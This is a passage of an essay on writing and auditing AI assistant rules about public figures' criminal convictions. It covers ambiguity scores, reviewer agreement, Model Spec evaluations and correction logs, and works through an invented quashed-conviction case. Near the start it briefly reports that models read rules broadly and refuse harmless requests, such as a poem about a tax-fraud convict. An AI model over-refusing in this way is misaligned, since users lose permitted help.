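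One remedy is to tell the models how to interpret a rule, much as courts choose between a law's literal wording and its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement on the five rules that He and colleagues tested, though no single way of interpreting them worked for all five. The other remedy is to rewrite the rule until different interpretations give the same result. Without instructions on interpretation, the models mostly read rules broadly, so an assistant told not to praise "serious criminals" might refuse to write a poem about someone convicted of tax fraud. Listing the offences the rule covers would prevent this.

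A developer can measure how much a rewrite helps. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, asked people whether a policy permits or prohibits each of a set of cases. If *p* is the average judgement that it permits a case, the disagreement score is

4 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The policy's ambiguity is the average over all the cases. Suppose 30 reviewers consider a poem praising a politician convicted of manslaughter. If the rule bars praise for "serious criminals" and 15 reviewers think it permits the poem, the score is 1. If the rule uses a published list that omits manslaughter and 29 think it permits the poem, the score falls to about 0.13.

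Dong and colleagues tested 20 university speech policies on Americans split evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, which is a sensible panel for a rule about politicians. Simulating the reviewers with AI is cheaper, but the simulated scores correlated only moderately with the human ones (0.48). Developers could use simulated reviewers to compare early drafts, but people should check the final one.

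There is little evidence that keeping a rule vague makes more people accept it. In public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, Dong and colleagues found no consistent sign that vaguer proposals won support from opposing groups. In a British experiment, people were less likely to agree strongly with vaguer statements, and hardly any more opponents were won over. These findings are correlations based on simulated ambiguity scores, so they don't show that vagueness caused the results. But a vague rule on convictions would also leave the assistant to settle the dispute itself each time a user asks for a poem about a convicted public figure.

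Detailed rules seem to produce more consistent judgements. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents containing many rulings on borderline cases. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. When models still disagreed, an AI tool identified the passage responsible and drafted a correction for a person to approve.

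People found the long documents harder to use. Three human reviewers disagreed about non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three AI models reading the same text disagreed in 84. The human reviewers sometimes flagged criticism of public figures without working through the written test, which would be a serious fault in a policy about politicians. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco and were testing their own method, and models that agree can all be wrong. The results still support giving reviewers a short version of the policy and keeping the full set of rulings for difficult cases.

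### How OpenAI writes and revises its rules

OpenAI tries to write rules clear enough that one person can use them to answer a realistic request and another can tell whether the answer complies. It pairs many rules with short examples of good and bad replies, usually to difficult requests. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. Revisions usually follow public complaints, problems found in testing, changes in safety policy or new products.

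Good examples are hard to write. Mowshowitz complains that many of those added in October 2026 have answers that several rules would produce, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in a hard case. An example in which the assistant refuses to invent a murder conviction would have this fault. Le Pen's speech is more useful because the false line differs only slightly from the true one.

The public may reject a rule even if it is clear. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that people agreed about 80 per cent of the time with a ranking of replies based on its Model Spec, and that political content was one of the areas where they tended to differ. A developer should therefore ask people from several political parties whether they understand its rule on convictions and whether they accept it.

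Even a clear and popular rule may not change what the model does. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec for behaviour it expects within the next three months, so current models may not yet follow some of its rules. OpenAI adds that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, can't cover every situation, and may produce the right answers for reasons that fail in new cases. A model trained on examples about Donald Trump might state his conviction correctly and still misstate a Brazilian senator's.

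### An audit in five parts

At least three people who did not write the rule apply it to the same cases without seeing one another's answers. The developer then calculates kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. If two reviewers agree on 90 per cent of cases and chance would produce 50 per cent, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The set of cases needs plenty of difficult ones and a fairly even mix of right and wrong replies. If each reviewer passes 95 per cent of the replies, chance alone produces about 90.5 per cent agreement, so 95 per cent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.47.

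**Unseen tests before each release.** OpenAI's public test of its Model Spec is a good starting point. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the document, each with a note on what counts as compliance. People label sample replies to check that the notes lead to the right verdict. A grading model then scores each reply from the model being tested five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

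That is fewer than three conversations for each part of the document, so the test can't show whether a model handles convictions well. Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view and note that it uses simple, everyday requests. A conviction policy needs hundreds of its own cases, plus the paired prompts that measure unequal treatment. The developer should keep some cases private, since a model may do well on published ones just because it trained on them. Once staff have used a private case to fix a fault, it is no longer unseen and needs a replacement.

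**Checks after rulings.** Staff keep a calendar of expected judgments for people in the register. On the day of a ruling, they update the record and ask the assistant about the person in several ways, with and without search. Pardons and prosecutors' decisions need the same checks but can come without notice, so an automatic news alert is also useful.

**Complaints and corrections.** *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a 2025 Bloomberg Government article by two lawyers, advises companies to investigate and correct false statements quickly once someone reports them, and to keep logs of prompts, replies and moderation decisions. For each complaint, the log should record when it arrived, the disputed statement, the evidence staff checked, and when repeated tests stopped producing the error. Measuring correction time only up to the first staff reply would make corrections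 look faster than they are. The developer also needs to limit how long it keeps the logs, because they will contain accusations against real people.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers publish test results for each behaviour they promise, results from real use after release, and accounts of serious violations. Developers would also describe how they make sure models follow the rules, including whether a named employee is responsible. To test how a model treats people with convictions, outsiders would need a fixed version of the model, its standing instructions, permission to send thousands of prompts, and the right to publish what they find.

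Publication could make the rules worse. Chan warns that pressure to show good results may lead developers to make their promises vague or drop the difficult ones. A company that keeps failing to "state the current status correctly" could change the rule to "try to reflect recent developments", which hardly any reply would break. Outsiders could guard against this by also scoring each new model against the old wording.

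### Pass marks and the people who would dispute them

No law or industry standard sets pass marks for these checks. The ones below are examples.

| Check | Example pass mark | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' agreement | Kappa of at least 0.8 | Supporters of flexible standards would say that only a rigid rule could reach this |
| Offence, court and status | Correct in 99 per cent of replies | A person misdescribed in the other 1 per cent would call that far too many |
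| Invented convictions | None in 3,000 replies | Privacy groups would say that the true rate could still be about one in 1,000 |
| Following the chosen clause | 95 per cent of replies | Outside researchers would ask how hard the cases were |
| Difference between parties in the effect of a conviction on refusals | Under 2 percentage points, including the margin of error | The party that does worse would want zero, and the developer would object to running thousands of pairs |
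| Correcting a false accusation | Within 24 hours | The accused person would want it sooner, and staff would want time to check that the complaint is true |

There is a strong objection to accepting 99 per cent accuracy, because an assistant that answers a million questions about people's records in a month would get 10,000 wrong. But even courts and newspapers make mistakes about convictions, so a developer can't demand perfection. It can treat some errors as worse than others. An invented conviction should block a release no matter how well the model does elsewhere, while a wrong date might only go on a list of faults to fix.

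Chan doubts that a score such as 95 per cent means much by itself, or that the difference between 95 and 98 per cent does. Scores mean more if the developer also publishes some of the cases and the failed replies, so that people can see whether the failures were clumsily worded or wrongly cleared someone.

### A conviction quashed on a Monday

Desmond Harrowfleet is an invented former mayor of an English town. In March 2025 a jury convicted him of wounding with intent, and he received seven years in prison. He denies the offence and says he will run for mayor again if his appeal succeeds. The developer's list of grave offences includes wounding with intent. Because he is seeking office, the developer has him in its register, with the status "under appeal" and a judgment due on Monday 9 November 2026.

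At 10.30 that morning, the Court of Appeal quashes his conviction because the trial judge failed to warn the jury properly about weak identification evidence. Prosecutors have until Thursday to say whether they want a retrial.

At 11.15 a user asks for a short biography. The model's training data ended in June, and the register still lists the conviction as under appeal. A ruling is due that day, so the assistant searches. Most of the results are about the trial, but one reports the judgment. The assistant writes, "On 9 November 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed his 2025 conviction for wounding with intent. Prosecutors have not yet said whether they will seek a retrial." It doesn't call him a convicted criminal or say the court found him innocent.

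Staff update the register at noon. Under the refusal position, the assistant can now write the poem of praise it refused on Sunday, because the conviction no longer stands. Waiting for Thursday's decision, as some people would prefer, would mean refusing because of a charge. Under equal help, the assistant would have written the poem on both days. An assistant that leaves out some findings would still mention the case in a biography because Harrowfleet is seeking office, but it could leave the case out if he had retired from public life.

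A local history app uses the same model with search switched off and an old copy of the register. At 2 pm it tells a user that Harrowfleet is serving seven years for wounding. His sister complains at 2.20. Staff confirm the ruling, send the app the new record and ask it about him in 50 different ways. Three answers, all to questions about where he lives now, still wrongly describe him as in prison. The old register had a separate entry for his sentence that nobody had updated. Staff correct it, and by 9.10 pm all 50 answers are right. The logged correction time is six hours and 50 minutes, within the 24-hour limit.

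Three reviewers apply the equal-help clause to a new speech for Harrowfleet that includes the line "The Court of Appeal has declared me innocent." Two reject the line because the court ruled only on the judge's warning. The third accepts it as ordinary campaign exaggeration. The developer adds the line to the policy as an example of a reply that breaks the policy, next to an acceptable version, "The Court of Appeal has quashed my conviction."

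On Thursday prosecutors announce that they will not seek a retrial. Under English law the quashed conviction now counts as an acquittal, so staff change the status to "quashed, acquitted" and test the assistant again. The assistant can now write in Harrowfleet's speech that he has been acquitted, but still not that a court declared him innocent, because no court did.

Before the next release, the developer writes new private test cases about quashed convictions, including some in which a retrial is still possible and some that run without search. In its next public report, the developer says that an app with an outdated register described a quashed conviction as current, gives the number of wrong replies and explains the fix. It leaves out Harrowfleet's name because printing it would link him to the false statement again.
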